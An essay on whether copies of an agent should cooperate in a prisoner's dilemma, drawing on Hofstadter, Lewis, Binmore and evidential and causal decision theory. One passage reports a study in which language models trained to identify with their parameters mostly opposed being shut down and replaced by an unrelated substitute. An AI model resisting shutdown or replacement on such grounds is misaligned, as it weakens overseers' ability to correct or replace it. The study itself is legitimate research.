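# Why cooperate with copies of oneself? The argument from mutual gain, its link to bargaining theory, and its limits when copies want different things

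## When do copies of one agent face a prisoner's dilemma?

Whether copies of one agent should cooperate with each other is a question in decision theory and game theory. The copies decide in the same way, and in many situations both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. Some writers take this as a reason for each copy to cooperate, and some go further and hold that each copy should treat the other copies' goals as its own. Both conclusions depend heavily on what the copies want, and copies do not always want the same things.

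### The game and its numbers

The usual model for the problem is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in early 1950, and Albert Tucker later supplied the story about prisoners. In the story, a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and makes each the same offer. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both keep silent, both get token sentences on a lesser charge. Keeping silent counts as cooperating with the accomplice, and confessing counts as defecting.

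In the one-shot version, the players meet once, choose without knowing each other's choices, and cannot reward or punish each other afterwards. The table gives a common set of payoffs, where higher numbers are better and the row player's number comes first.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists write R for the payoff when both cooperate (here 3), P for the payoff when both defect (1), T for the payoff of defecting alone (5) and S for the payoff of cooperating alone (0). Any numbers with T > R > P > S make a prisoner's dilemma. The values here are the defaults in Axelrod, a software library for simulating the game, according to its page *Play Contexts and Generic Prisoner's Dilemma*.

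If the other player cooperates, defecting yields 5 and cooperating yields 3. If the other player defects, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. Defecting yields more whatever the other player does, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperating. To make this argument, a player needs to know only its own payoffs and can ignore the other player's payoffs and reasoning.

When both players follow the argument, they get 1 each, though they could have had 3 each. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no change would improve it for one party without making another worse off. Mutual defection is not Pareto optimal, because both players would do better under mutual cooperation. The other three outcomes are. For example, a player who defects alone gets 5, the highest payoff, and any change that helps the player with 0 leaves the defector with less. Pareto optimality therefore rules out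 1 each but does not single out 3 each. Arguments about copies depend instead on the simpler comparison of 3 each with 1 each.

The difference between R and P, here 2 units, is each player's gain from trade, meaning how much better off it is with an agreed joint outcome than without agreement. The game can also describe a literal trade. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bill owns a blue cap and Rose owns a red one, but each likes the colour of the other's cap better. Each can keep their cap or hand it over. Suppose each values their own cap at V and the other's at kV, with k greater than 1. If both keep their caps, each has V. If both hand them over, each has kV. If only one hands over a cap, that player has nothing and the other has V + kV. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, and with V = 1 and k = 3 they match the table except that T is 4.

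The payoffs are often also required to make R at least the average of T and S. With T at 5 and S at 0 the average is 2.5, so an R of 3 meets the condition. If T were 8, two players who could toss a coin to decide which of them defects would expect 4 each, and mutual cooperation would no longer be the best they could do together.

All of this assumes that the payoffs already count everything a player cares about. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, objected that the prison story doesn't fit its payoff table, because most people care a little about an accomplice and don't prefer to go free while the other serves the sentence. In his substitute, humans need a substance to cure a fatal disease, and a machine wants the same substance to make paperclips. There the humans really would prefer to take everything. A commenter who teaches game theory replied that textbooks already define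 payoffs to include any concern for the other player, but that students keep missing this. The mistake is even more likely with copies, because a reader who imagines meeting an exact duplicate is likely to add some fellow feeling that the payoffs already include or that the duplicates lack.

### Why the same design can have different wants

A copy is an agent that is made by duplicating another and has the same way of deciding. It may be in a different position from the original, and it may want different things. Wanting different things can seem contradictory, because we would expect a good duplicate to want what the original wants.

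Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, gives the example of two nationalists who live in different countries and both believe "my country right or wrong". Their creeds are worded identically but refer to different countries, so they would conflict if those countries went to war. Armstrong is writing about agents who may have been duplicated or may have forgotten an earlier waking, and he does not assume that such agents care about each other. He remarks that it is not obvious that someone on Monday would give up a chocolate so that her Tuesday self, who will not remember Monday, could have three.

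Skalse (2018), in *Two agents can have the same source code*, makes the same point about programs. He defines a utility function as a function from possible states of the world to numbers, and says that an agent optimises a utility function when it pushes its surroundings towards states with higher numbers. If two copies of a program with the goal "gain resources" share an environment, each pushes towards states in which it holds the resources itself, so their utility functions differ even though their code is identical.

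Robert Miles, commenting on the post, traced the difference to words like "me" and "I". A line of code such as "maximise the resources that I control" does not assign a number to any state of the world until someone specifies which agent is running it, and so what "I" refers to. Suppose the design contains a function g(i, w) that scores a world w from the standpoint of an agent i. Copy 1 then has the utility function u₁(w) = g(1, w) and copy 2 has u₂(w) = g(2, w). The copies agree about every possible world if i makes no difference to g, and disagree about some if it does. A goal that depends on i in this way is called an indexical goal. In another commenter's example, Alice wants dollars in her own wallet and her clone Bob wants dollars in his, so they fight over dollars.

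Copies in different positions don't necessarily want different things, though the discussion under Skalse's post shows how easily people confuse the two. Chris van Merwijk argued there that two identical worms must have different utility functions simply because they are in different places. Another reader objected that, by the post's own definitions, such agents could be optimising the same utility function through different actions. The objection seems right for goals that don't refer to the agent itself. Two copies that both want as much forest as possible will plant trees in different valleys, and neither would mind if the other planted more. Van Merwijk's claim is more plausible if each worm wants something for its own body, but then the goal is indexical, whether or not a worm can represent "I".

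The goals of two copies can be related in three ways. The copies may share a goal that does not mention "I", such as more forest. They may have the same indexical goal, such as "more resources for me", where "me" refers to a different copy in each case. Or their goals may have come to differ in more than whom they refer to, so that one copy wants forest and the other wants farmland.

Copies can share a goal without caring about each other, and an indexical goal can be unselfish. Armstrong describes an agent devoted to a single cause, such as the number of paperclips or the value of a company's shares, for which its own life and pleasure, and everyone else's, are entirely secondary. Such an agent agrees with its copy about everything but does not care about the copy at all. *Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat* (Hammerton, 2020) discusses a case from the philosopher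 Derek Parfit in which each of two parents can save either their own child from a lesser harm or the other's child from a greater one. Whatever the other does, each parent better serves the goal of protecting "my child" by saving their own, yet both children end up worse off if both parents do this. The dilemma arises because each parent aims to protect their own child, even though neither parent is selfish.

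Hammerton also discusses an example from Andrew Forcehimes and Luke Semrau in which the indexical aim is a moral one. Charlie and Debbie each have a desire to kill and will each kill three children. Each has one dose of a drug that prevents one killing if the owner takes it and two if the other person does. Suppose each of them aims, as many moral codes would have it, that *I* kill as few as possible. Someone who keeps the dose and also receives the other's kills no one. Each kills one if they exchange doses and two if both keep them, and someone who gives a dose away and gets nothing kills three. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, with fewer killings as the better payoff. If only the aim changes, so that both want as few killings as possible by anyone, there is no dilemma. Giving the dose away prevents two killings and keeping it prevents one, whatever the other person does, so both give.

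What an agent means by "I" can vary, and whether two copies are rivals can vary with it. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained five language models on short dialogues stating what the model is, such as its file of trained parameters or one particular running process. The dialogues contained no preferences or intentions. They then told each model about another deployment with the same parameters, context, objective and preferences, and asked whether that deployment was the model itself. The answer was yes in fewer than 1% of responses before training, in 70% after training to identify with the parameters, and in none after training to identify with the running process. When a maintainer proposed to shut down the current deployment and give its work to a substitute, the models that identified with their parameters approved in 74% of responses if the substitute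 was identical and in 18% if it was unrelated.

These are answers to described scenarios rather than choices in a game played for payoffs, but they still bear on the analysis. Two copies can share even an indexical-sounding goal such as "keep me in existence", depending on what "me" means. If it means a set of parameters that both copies run on, they have the same goal. If it means this process, each copy has the goal of its own survival. The wording of a goal is therefore only a rough guide to whether copies share it, and the test is whether they rank outcomes alike.

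Copies can have goals that differ in content only if something changes them after duplication, such as different instructions or memories, or if someone tampers with the duplication itself. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) open *How to Count AIs* with an imagined case in which an AI agent makes seventeen copies of itself to repair a home internet connection. They ask whether the result is one agent or eighteen, "each with its own tasks and memory". They answer that a cluster of AI copies may have identical goals, competing goals, or a mix of the two, so a common origin does not determine whether their goals match.

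Copies whose goals differ in content can face a prisoner's dilemma, just as copies with the same indexical goal can. The conditions for a dilemma compare each player's payoffs only with that player's other payoffs, so Yudkowsky can measure one player's payoffs in human lives and the other's in paperclips. But goals with different content do not guarantee a dilemma. One copy may want something the other is indifferent to, in which case both can get what they want. Or the two may want exact opposites, so that every gain for one is a loss for the other. Mutual cooperation then cannot be better for both than mutual defection, as a prisoner's dilemma requires.

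### Copies that want the same outcomes

The result is simpler when copies share a goal. If the payoffs are those in the first table but both copies want the highest total, regardless of which copy receives what, each cell holds a single number on which both agree.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 6 | 5 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 2 |

If the other copy cooperates, cooperating gives 6 and defecting gives 5. If the other copy defects, cooperating gives 5 and defecting gives 2. Cooperating is better in both cases, so it now strictly dominates, as defecting did before. Two copies that follow the standard theory of rational choice will therefore both cooperate and get 6 each, the best outcome in the table, without needing to trust or predict each other.

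These copies are not in a prisoner's dilemma. A dilemma requires that each player prefer defecting alone to cooperating together, and a copy that wants a high total prefers the 6 from cooperating together to the 5 from defecting alone. A comment on *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* makes the point more generally. If two players give equal weight to both payoffs, they assign the same number to every outcome, so one cannot rate an outcome at 5 while the other rates it at 0. Almeida (1999) reaches much the same result for moral principles. If a principle ranks outcomes from an impersonal point of view, the ranking is the same for every agent, and pursuing it is not collectively irrational in the familiar prisoner's dilemmas. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological ethics* explains an old contrast in ethics between egoism, which gives each person a distinct aim (I pursue my welfare,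 you yours), and a simple consequentialism, which gives everyone a common aim because everyone has reason to promote the general welfare.

If each copy counts its own payoff in full and the other's at some fraction, the game they face depends on both the fraction and the payoffs. With the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma when the fraction is below one quarter, and cooperation dominates when it is above two thirds. In between, each copy does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. Different payoffs change these thresholds, so copies can care a good deal about each other and still face the standard dilemma. The same comment gives an example in which each player gives the other's payoff half the weight of its own. A lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator loses 5, while mutual cooperation still gives 3 each and mutual defection 1 each.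 Averaging the two players' payoffs with those weights gives exactly 5, 3, 1 and 0.

Adding the payoffs in the table of totals assumes that a unit for one copy is comparable to a unit for the other. This is natural if the payoffs are money for one cause, but less obvious if they are two agents' satisfactions. Cooperation dominates in the table because the total with one cooperator, 5, lies between the totals with two and with none. If T were 8, the total with one cooperator would be 8, and copies that cared only about the total would want exactly one of them to defect.

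Copies could also share a goal other than maximizing the total, such as making the worse-off of the two do as well as possible. Both copies then value the outcome at 3 if both cooperate, 0 if only one does, and 1 if neither does. They again agree about every outcome, so they don't face a prisoner's dilemma. But cooperation no longer dominates, since a copy that expects the other to defect does better to defect as well. Two copies with identical goals could therefore end up with 1 because each suspects the other will defect, though communicating beforehand would help.

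Copies that agree about every outcome cannot bargain with each other. In a trade, each party gives up something it wants for something it wants more, and they need an agreement because neither would give up its part for nothing. Rose, for example, gives Bill the red cap to get the blue one. If both wanted only for the two of them to be as content as possible overall, each would hand over a cap without waiting for the other's, and they would have no terms to negotiate. Such copies can still share information and coordinate, but neither has a concession to make, because helping the other never requires it to give up anything it wants.

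The argument that copies should cooperate because they gain from trade assumes that they want at least partly different things. This is awkward for the view that copies cooperate easily because they are so alike, since copies that want exactly the same outcome have nothing to trade. Copies that share an indexical goal, such as "I get the resources", do want different outcomes, because "I" refers to a different copy each time, and so they compete. But conflict alone doesn't make a gain from trade possible. If two copies both prefer red caps to blue, and one has the red cap and the other the blue, no swap benefits both. They need to be in different positions, with each holding something worth more to the other, as when one has spare water and no food and the other has spare food and no water.

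When copies are in a real dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each of them 3 and mutual defection gives each of them 1. This comparison can be used to support three different claims. One is that mutual cooperation is better for both copies than mutual defection. This is true by definition, since it only restates that R is greater than P for each copy, and no theory of rational choice denies it.

Decision theorists dispute whether each copy has reason to cooperate, even when the copies are perfect. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, report that many decision theorists think it rational to defect against a perfect copy of oneself, because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the copy does. Others object that identical agents must act alike, so the only possible outcomes are 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. One can grant that both copies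 would be better off if they both cooperated and still deny that this gives either of them, choosing alone, a reason to cooperate.

The remaining claim is that each copy has reason to adopt the other's ends. Doing so would change what a copy wants, whereas cooperating requires a change only in what it does. If a copy fully adopted the other's ends, its payoffs would be those in the table of totals. A copy that merely cooperates still has the payoffs in the first table, so it acts to get 3 for each copy but would still prefer to get 5 itself.

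## Is mutual cooperation being better a reason for one copy to cooperate?

The comparison between mutual cooperation and mutual defection concerns pairs of choices, and each copy makes only one choice. An argument that a single copy should cooperate therefore has to add something about how the two choices go together. The best-known attempt goes like this, from the standpoint of one copy:

1. The other copy will choose whatever I choose.
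2. So only two outcomes can occur: both of us cooperate, or both of us defect.
3. I get 3 if both of us cooperate and 1 if both of us defect.
4. So I should cooperate.

Step 3 holds in any prisoner's dilemma. Step 1 is a factual claim about the players and may be false. Philosophers argue most about the move to step 4, which assumes that I should choose the act that goes with the better of the possible outcomes, whether or not my act causes that outcome.

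### From two good students to two copies

Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, traces the argument to a 1966 book by the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. The players in that version are completely rational and know everything about the situation, and each knows that the other is rational, but they are not copies. One player can then reason that the other, being very similar and in the same position, will reach the same decision, just as two good students get the same answer to a sum. According to Howard, Rapoport did not press the argument strongly and later preferred a different way out of the dilemma.

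The philosopher Lawrence Davis took up the argument in 1977 and again in 1985. *Common Knowledge and Davis's Argument from Symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995) describes his version as an attempt to show that, under certain conditions, rational players should cooperate even if they face the dilemma only once.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the argument famous in a June 1983 *Scientific American* column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter 1985). He compares the players to two schoolchildren at opposite ends of the United States who both divide 507 by 13. Both get 39, although neither influences the other, because arithmetic is the same everywhere. If reasoning alone settles what to do in the dilemma, he argues, then everyone who reasons correctly will reach the same answer, so each player only has to ask which shared answer is better for them. Hofstadter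 calls players superrational if they are rational, rely on each other to be rational, rely on each other to rely on this, and so on.

The arithmetic comparison supports step 1 much better than step 4. The schoolgirl can be sure that the boy will write whatever the correct answer is, but she can't determine the correct answer by asking which one she would like. Offering both children a prize if 507 divided by 13 were 49 would give neither of them a reason to conclude that it is 49. Similarly, if defecting is rational, a world in which rational players all cooperate is as impossible as one in which the answer is 49, even if it would be a nicer world. Hofstadter's argument works only if cooperating is rational partly because the shared outcome is better. That may be true, but the players' common rationality doesn't establish it.

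Step 1 is better supported for copies, because they don't have to be rational to choose alike. Lewis (1979) remarks in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that Davis considers partners who are alike because both are rational, but that partners could also be alike because they are prone to the same sorts of irrationality. Two copies with the same bad habit of thought will make the same mistake. We also no longer need to assume that exactly one choice is rational.

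The name superrationality now also covers arguments from similarity. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) applies the idea to agents too far apart ever to interact. Oesterheld prefers to base it on similar ways of deciding, which he considers more rigorous than basing it on common rationality. If exact copies decide deterministically in exactly the same circumstances, one cannot cooperate while the other defects. Copies can also differ slightly. One may have forgotten a childhood memory, be better at basketball, or read the rules of the game in a different typeface. As long as such differences don't affect the reasoning, each copy's choice remains strong evidence of what the other chooses.

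Step 2 needs a small change if the copies can toss coins, since two copies that both decide by coin toss may still act differently. Hofstadter checks this case. If both players cooperate with the same probability x, each player's expected payoff is 1 + 3x − x² with the standard payoffs. This rises until x = 1, so certain cooperation is still best. If T were 8, the expected payoff would be 1 + 6x − 4x², which peaks at 3.25 when x is three quarters. Matched copies do best by always cooperating exactly when R is at least the average of T and S, an extra condition that many definitions of the dilemma include.

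### What twenty friends did

Hofstadter tried the argument out on twenty friends. He sent them all the same letter, asking each for a single choice, C or D, to play against each of the other nineteen. *Scientific American* paid the standard payoffs in dollars. Each person would get $57 if everyone sent C and $19 if everyone sent D. If only one person sent D, that person would get $95 and the others $54 each. The letter told the recipients to maximise their own winnings rather than try to beat the others, not to count on sharing the money later, and to consult nobody.

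Fourteen defected and received $43 each, and six cooperated and received $15 each. Hofstadter had expected a majority for cooperation.

The friends' explanations are more informative than the count. Sidney Nagel wanted to cooperate and lost sleep over it, but could not justify it, because his choice would not affect anyone else's and he might as well treat the other choices as fixed. Martin Gardner complained of an endless regress, compared the problem to Newcomb's paradox, and defected with regret. The cooperators did not help Hofstadter's case much. Chris Morgan flipped a coin. Dan Dennett said he would feel better with $3 gained by cooperating than with $10 gained by defecting, and Charles Brenner did not want an international journal to record him as a defector. Hofstadter says the cooperators chose C for the wrong reasons. Dennett and Brenner also cared about things that the dollar payoffs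 leave out, so it is doubtful that they faced a prisoner's dilemma.

Scott Buresh came closest to the argument. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, supposed that he was typical, and concluded that six or seven people would cooperate. He calculated that a defector would then make about three times as much as a cooperator, so he defected. His estimate was accurate. But he used his inclinations as evidence about what the others would do, and didn't use his final decision in the same way. Hofstadter objects that the others could make the same calculation, and that it would favour defecting however many people cooperated.

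The result is discouraging as a test of whether people accept the argument, but the letter was not a clean test. It described the recipients as very bright, and about equally so, but did not tell them that they would all reason alike. Hofstadter later wished he had included a paragraph stressing their rationality. The friends also did not behave much like copies. They split fourteen to six, so 106 of the 190 possible pairs, or 56%, made the same choice. If twenty people had each independently cooperated with a 30% chance, about 58% of pairs would be expected to match.

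However, a single round isn't enough to measure the correlation the argument requires. Oesterheld points out that it makes sense to call such decisions correlated only if probabilities express what someone should believe. If two similar agents both repeated the same choice in every round, the record would show no correlation, because neither choice would ever vary. The argument depends on what a player who has not yet decided should expect of the other after learning its own decision.

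### The other copy's choice is already out of reach

Causal decision theory, the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects, starts from Nagel's observation. Let q be the probability that the other copy cooperates. Since nothing I do affects its choice, q is the same whether I cooperate or defect. My expected payoff is 3q if I cooperate and 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q, if I defect. Defecting is therefore better by 1 + q, which is positive however likely the other copy is to cooperate.

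A defender of this view can accept steps 1 to 3. Lewis holds that defecting is rational however alike the two partners are, and however certain they are of deciding alike. Suppose the other copy chose a minute ago and its answer is in a sealed envelope. A friend who had read the answer and wanted me to do well would tell me to defect whether the other copy had cooperated or defected, so I know what the friend would advise without hearing it. Because we are alike, I can use my choice to predict the answer in the envelope, but I can't change it. Cooperating would be evidence that the other copy had cooperated too, but it would leave me with less money than defecting.

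Hofstadter also considers the sealed envelopes and recommends cooperating, though he doesn't think this changes anything in them. A child who first gets 49 for 507 divided by 13 and then corrects it to 39 will change her mind about what the other children wrote, but their papers stay the same. Likewise, someone persuaded by an argument for defecting should conclude that it has already persuaded the others. This is a good answer to anyone who suspects backward causation, but it doesn't answer a causal theorist, who agrees about what to believe but denies that it bears on what to do.

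Supporters of cooperation also point to the results. Copies that cooperate with each other get 3 each, while copies that defect get 1 each, which supporters consider a poor result for a policy that is supposed to be rational. Causal decision theorists reply that the cooperators had cooperative partners, which they did nothing to bring about, and that each of them would have got 5 by defecting. The defectors had uncooperative partners, and defecting was the best response. This reply is consistent, but copies who follow it can foresee that they will get only 1 each. Collins (2022), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma Paradox*, finds this result unsettling but denies that it reveals any fault in the prisoners' reasoning.

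Collins also argues that cooperation is unstable. A prisoner who concludes that both will stay silent should see that confessing instead would save a year in jail. This overlooks that a copy who has followed the same reasoning so far will see the same opportunity and switch too. Hofstadter illustrates the difficulty with a music lover who wants to hear one of two concerts and hopes that a friend with identical tastes will go to the other and report back. The more alike their tastes are, the more useful the report would be, but the less likely the friend is to go to the other concert.

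Collins also objects that calculations based on matching choices falsely assume that one prisoner's decision is conditional on the other's. But these calculations need only conditional probabilities, which don't require one decision to influence the other. A falling barometer makes a storm more probable without causing it, and one copy's defection makes its twin's defection more probable in the same way. The causal theorist has to accept that such probabilities are accurate but say that choosers should ignore them. The disagreement is over what I should hold fixed when I ask what would happen if I defected. A causal theorist holds the other copy's act fixed, because I can't influence it. Critics answer that the calculation should exclude the 5 I would get by defecting while an exact copy cooperates, because that outcome cannot happen.

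### Lewis and the two boxes

The same disagreement had already arisen over Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a transparent box holds a thousand dollars and an opaque box holds either a million or nothing. The chooser may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the chooser would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. People who take both boxes argue that the contents are fixed, so taking both yields a thousand dollars more than taking the opaque box alone. People who take only the opaque box argue that those who do so nearly always find the million.

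Lewis argues that the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems, one for each prisoner. He replaces the jail sentences with money. Each prisoner can take a thousand dollars or leave it, and receives a million if the other prisoner leaves theirs. Taking the thousand counts as defecting. A prisoner who defects alone gets $1,001,000 (T), and one who cooperates alone gets nothing (S). Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate (R) and $1,000 if both defect (P), so this is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

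In both this dilemma and Newcomb's problem, I can take a thousand or leave it, and I may also get a million, though nothing I do now affects whether I get it. The two seem to differ in what the million depends on. I get it in Newcomb's problem if and only if the predictor foresaw that I would leave my thousand, and in this dilemma if and only if you leave yours.

Lewis closes this gap in three steps. First, the prediction can come before, during or after my choice, as long as my choice has no influence on it. Second, nobody has to actually make a prediction. It is enough that my getting the million depends on the result of some process that could be used to predict my choice, such as putting a replica of me in a replica of my situation and seeing whether it takes its thousand. Third, the replica doesn't have to be a good one, and the most readily available one is another person in the same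 predicament, such as you, my fellow prisoner. So getting my million if you leave your thousand is a special case of getting it if a potentially predictive process indicates that I will leave mine. The same reasoning applies to your million.

The stage with the replica idealises ordinary prisoners but literally describes copies, so the proof fits copies better than anyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez among those who dispute the proof, arguing that the two puzzles differ significantly.

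If the proof is right, anyone who leaves the thousand because such people usually get the million should also cooperate with a partner who is similar enough, and anyone who takes both boxes on grounds of dominance, as Lewis does, should defect even against an exact copy. The proof doesn't show which pair of choices is correct, and philosophers have not agreed on one. Oesterheld cites a survey of professional philosophers, published in 2014, in which about 30% favoured taking both boxes and 20% favoured taking one, with specialists in decision theory especially likely to favour both. Oesterheld himself finds the arguments against causal decision theory much more convincing than those for it.

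Prisoner's dilemmas are, as Lewis observes, deplorably common, so the proof also removes one reason some people give for dismissing Newcomb's problem, namely that its predictor is so far-fetched that our intuitions about it are worthless.

### Do players who must match face a dilemma at all?

The game theorist Ken Binmore rejects the whole line of argument. In *Why all the fuss?* (2015), he calls the standard analysis of the dilemma trivial and the attempts to refute it fallacious. His mother used to ask what would happen if everybody behaved as badly as he did, and his answer is "I am not everybody; I am just me." He finds the same mistake in Kant's rule that one should act only on a maxim one could will as a universal law, and he gives Kant the same answer.

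This is a fair reply to his mother, since Binmore's misbehaving did not mean that everyone else would. It is weaker when the question is about a copy of oneself, because the copy probably will do the same.

Binmore has a different objection for that case, made in an extended 1994 rebuttal that the Stanford Encyclopedia cites. If two players are bound to match, one can't cooperate while the other defects. Each player is in effect choosing between payoffs of 3 and 1, which is a one-person decision with an obvious answer. Such players may well cooperate, but they are not playing a prisoner's dilemma, so they don't show that cooperating in one is rational.

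One answer is that the dilemma doesn't require the two prisoners' choices to be independent, so independence is an extra assumption. *A Case for Cooperation* observes that descriptions of the game put the prisoners in separate cells, unable to communicate, and that readers infer from this that their choices are unrelated. But separate cells only prevent the prisoners from influencing each other, and their choices can still be related. The definition of the dilemma specifies each player's options and payoffs, but not how probable each combination of choices is. Related choices also leave each player's options intact, just as two sisters who always order the same dish can each still choose from the whole menu.

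A related worry is that two players running the same program are one individual, so no game takes place between them. Howard replies that the programs could share only the subroutine they use for the dilemma and be very different in every other way. They would still match in the dilemma, and it would be natural to count them as two individuals, as we do with twins. Another reason to count two is that each copy wants its own payoff of 5, and paying one does not pay the other.

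The objection is weaker when the copies are imperfect. If the other copy does as I do nine times in ten, all four outcomes can occur, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma by any definition. Yet most of the case for cooperating remains. The objection therefore applies, at most, to exact copies in identical circumstances.

Even for exact copies, Binmore's reply does little to support defection. If they are really choosing between 3 each for cooperating and 1 each for defecting, they should cooperate, and defenders of cooperation only have to stop calling the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. Lewis could not accept this description of the choice, because he thinks the twins do face a dilemma and should defect. The two best-known replies to the argument therefore contradict each other about the case that matters most for copies. Binmore is right that the proof that defecting dominates still holds for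 twins, but their case raises doubt about whether dominance is a good guide when the other player's choice is correlated with one's own.

Howard develops Binmore's own suggestion that players might be able to read each other's way of thinking. In his imaginary tournament, each player is a computer program that receives the text of its opponent's program before moving. The payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0. A program called MIRROR cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. With five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect, each MIRROR scores 13 points and each defector scores 9. A MIRROR gets two points from each of its four twins and one from each of the five defectors. Howard wrote a BASIC program that stores its instructions once as data and checks the opponent's text against them, to show that a program can recognise its own text without containing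 an endless series of copies of itself.

MIRROR makes cooperation between copies seem straightforward, and Howard thinks it completely clarifies Rapoport's argument. It seems to me less helpful for deciding what one copy should choose. A programmer who enters several MIRRORs causes them all to cooperate, so a causal theorist can recommend entering them. That is a reason to design copies to cooperate, or to commit oneself before being copied, but a copy that already exists and is still free to defect is in a different position. MIRROR's cooperation is also fragile, since a few extra spaces in another version's text would stop it from counting as a copy.

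### How alike the copies have to be

Evidential decision theory is the view that one should choose the act that, taken as evidence, makes the best outcome most to be expected. It supports cooperation with an exact copy, and it also says how far short of exact a copy may fall. Let p be the chance that the other copy does as I do, whichever act I choose. If I cooperate, I get R with probability p and S otherwise. If I defect, I get P with probability p and T otherwise. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when

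pR + (1 − p)S > pP + (1 − p)T.

Collecting the terms in p gives

p > (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P)).

With the standard payoffs, the threshold is 5/(5 + 2), or about 71%. A copy that expects the other to match it four times in five should cooperate, and one that expects a match two times in three should defect. The threshold varies a good deal from game to game.

| Game | T | R | P | S | Cooperate if p exceeds |
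|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard payoffs | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.714 |
| Howard's tournament | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.750 |
| Collins's prisoners (years in jail, as losses) | 0 | −1 | −5 | −10 | 0.714 |
| Lewis's prisoners (dollars) | 1,001,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.5005 |

The threshold is always above one half, because T − S is always larger than R − P. It comes close to one half when defecting benefits a player little and harms the other a lot, as in Lewis's version. In that case, the two theories conflict even if the replica is barely more reliable than a coin toss. Below the threshold, both theories imply that one should defect.

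Similar players can match at a high rate even when my choice tells me nothing about the other player's, so that rate is not the same as p. Suppose the other player defects 95% of the time whatever I do. We will nearly always match if I defect, but only 5% of the time if I cooperate. The general test uses two probabilities: a, the chance that the other player cooperates if I do, and b, the chance that it cooperates if I defect. With the standard payoffs, cooperating is better when 3a exceeds 1 + 4b. If b is 10%, a has to be above 47%. If b is 30%, a has to be above 73%.

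A copy may also be unsure whether its choice is linked to the other's at all. *What if Alice is uncertain whether she and Bob are decision-entangled?* treats Bob as either certain to do what Alice does or choosing independently of her. With the standard payoffs, Alice should cooperate if her credence in a link exceeds (1 + g)/(3 + g), where g is the chance that an unlinked Bob cooperates. This threshold, which lies between one third and one half, is lower than 5/7 because 5/7 is the required chance of matching, and unlinked players can also match by luck. If an unlinked Bob is as likely to cooperate as not, unlinked players match half the time, so the required credence of 3/7 in a link amounts to a 5/7 chance of matching.

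With many players, a weaker correlation can be enough. In the donation game, which Oesterheld adapts from Hofstadter's letter, each of twenty participants can either add $2 to the payoff of every other participant or add $5 to their own. Each cares only about their own bank balance. If all cooperate, each gets $38, and if all defect, each gets $5. A lone defector gets $43 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Defecting pays exactly $5 more than cooperating, whatever the others do. On the evidential view, cooperating is worthwhile if a participant should expect over 2.5 more of the other nineteen to cooperate if they cooperate than if they defect. If each of the others matches the participant's choice with the same probability, a probability above 57% is enough.

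Oesterheld doesn't expect even this game to produce much cooperation among ordinary people. He wouldn't treat his own decision as near-conclusive evidence of what the others will do, and he thinks people usually know too much about each other for the argument to apply. In one of his examples, a postal worker who has become almost perfect at predicting the answers tells a participant, just before the participant mails their card, that eighteen of the other nineteen will defect. The participant's own choice now adds almost nothing to that information, so evidential decision theory also recommends defecting. It would do so even if the postal worker had predicted that all nineteen would cooperate, since defecting would then earn $43 and cooperating $38. Unless the participants committed to cooperating beforehand, giving every participant such a forecast leads nearly all of them to defect, and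 they do worse than they would have without one. Copies can face the same problem, because a copy that sees the other's move before choosing learns nothing more about that move from its own choice.

R exceeds P for strangers as well as for copies. When a stranger's choice is unrelated to mine, a and b are equal, and I should defect under both evidential and causal decision theory, however much we would both gain from mutual cooperation. So comparing the two outcomes gives a single player no reason to cooperate unless correlation makes those outcomes the likely ones. On the evidential view, a smaller gain requires a stronger correlation. If P were 2 instead of 1, the threshold would rise from 71% to 83%, and if P were 2.9 it would be 98%. The fact that mutual cooperation is better settles what an evidential decision theorist should do only when the other copy is certain to match, and a causal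 decision theorist would defect even then.

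## Would an agent choose, before being copied, to serve all its copies' ends?

A causal decision theorist defects against an exact copy because neither copy's choice can affect the other's. Before the agent is copied, however, there is only one agent, and if it commits itself to a course of action, both copies inherit the commitment, which causes both of their choices.

Suppose a machine will duplicate an agent tonight, and the two copies will play the prisoner's dilemma tomorrow for the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The agent cares only about what it will receive itself, and it thinks it is equally likely to wake up as either copy. It therefore values a plan that gives copy 1 a payoff of a and copy 2 a payoff of b at (a + b)/2.

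| Plan | Copy 1 gets | Copy 2 gets | Worth to the agent beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only copy 1 defects | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Only copy 2 defects | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

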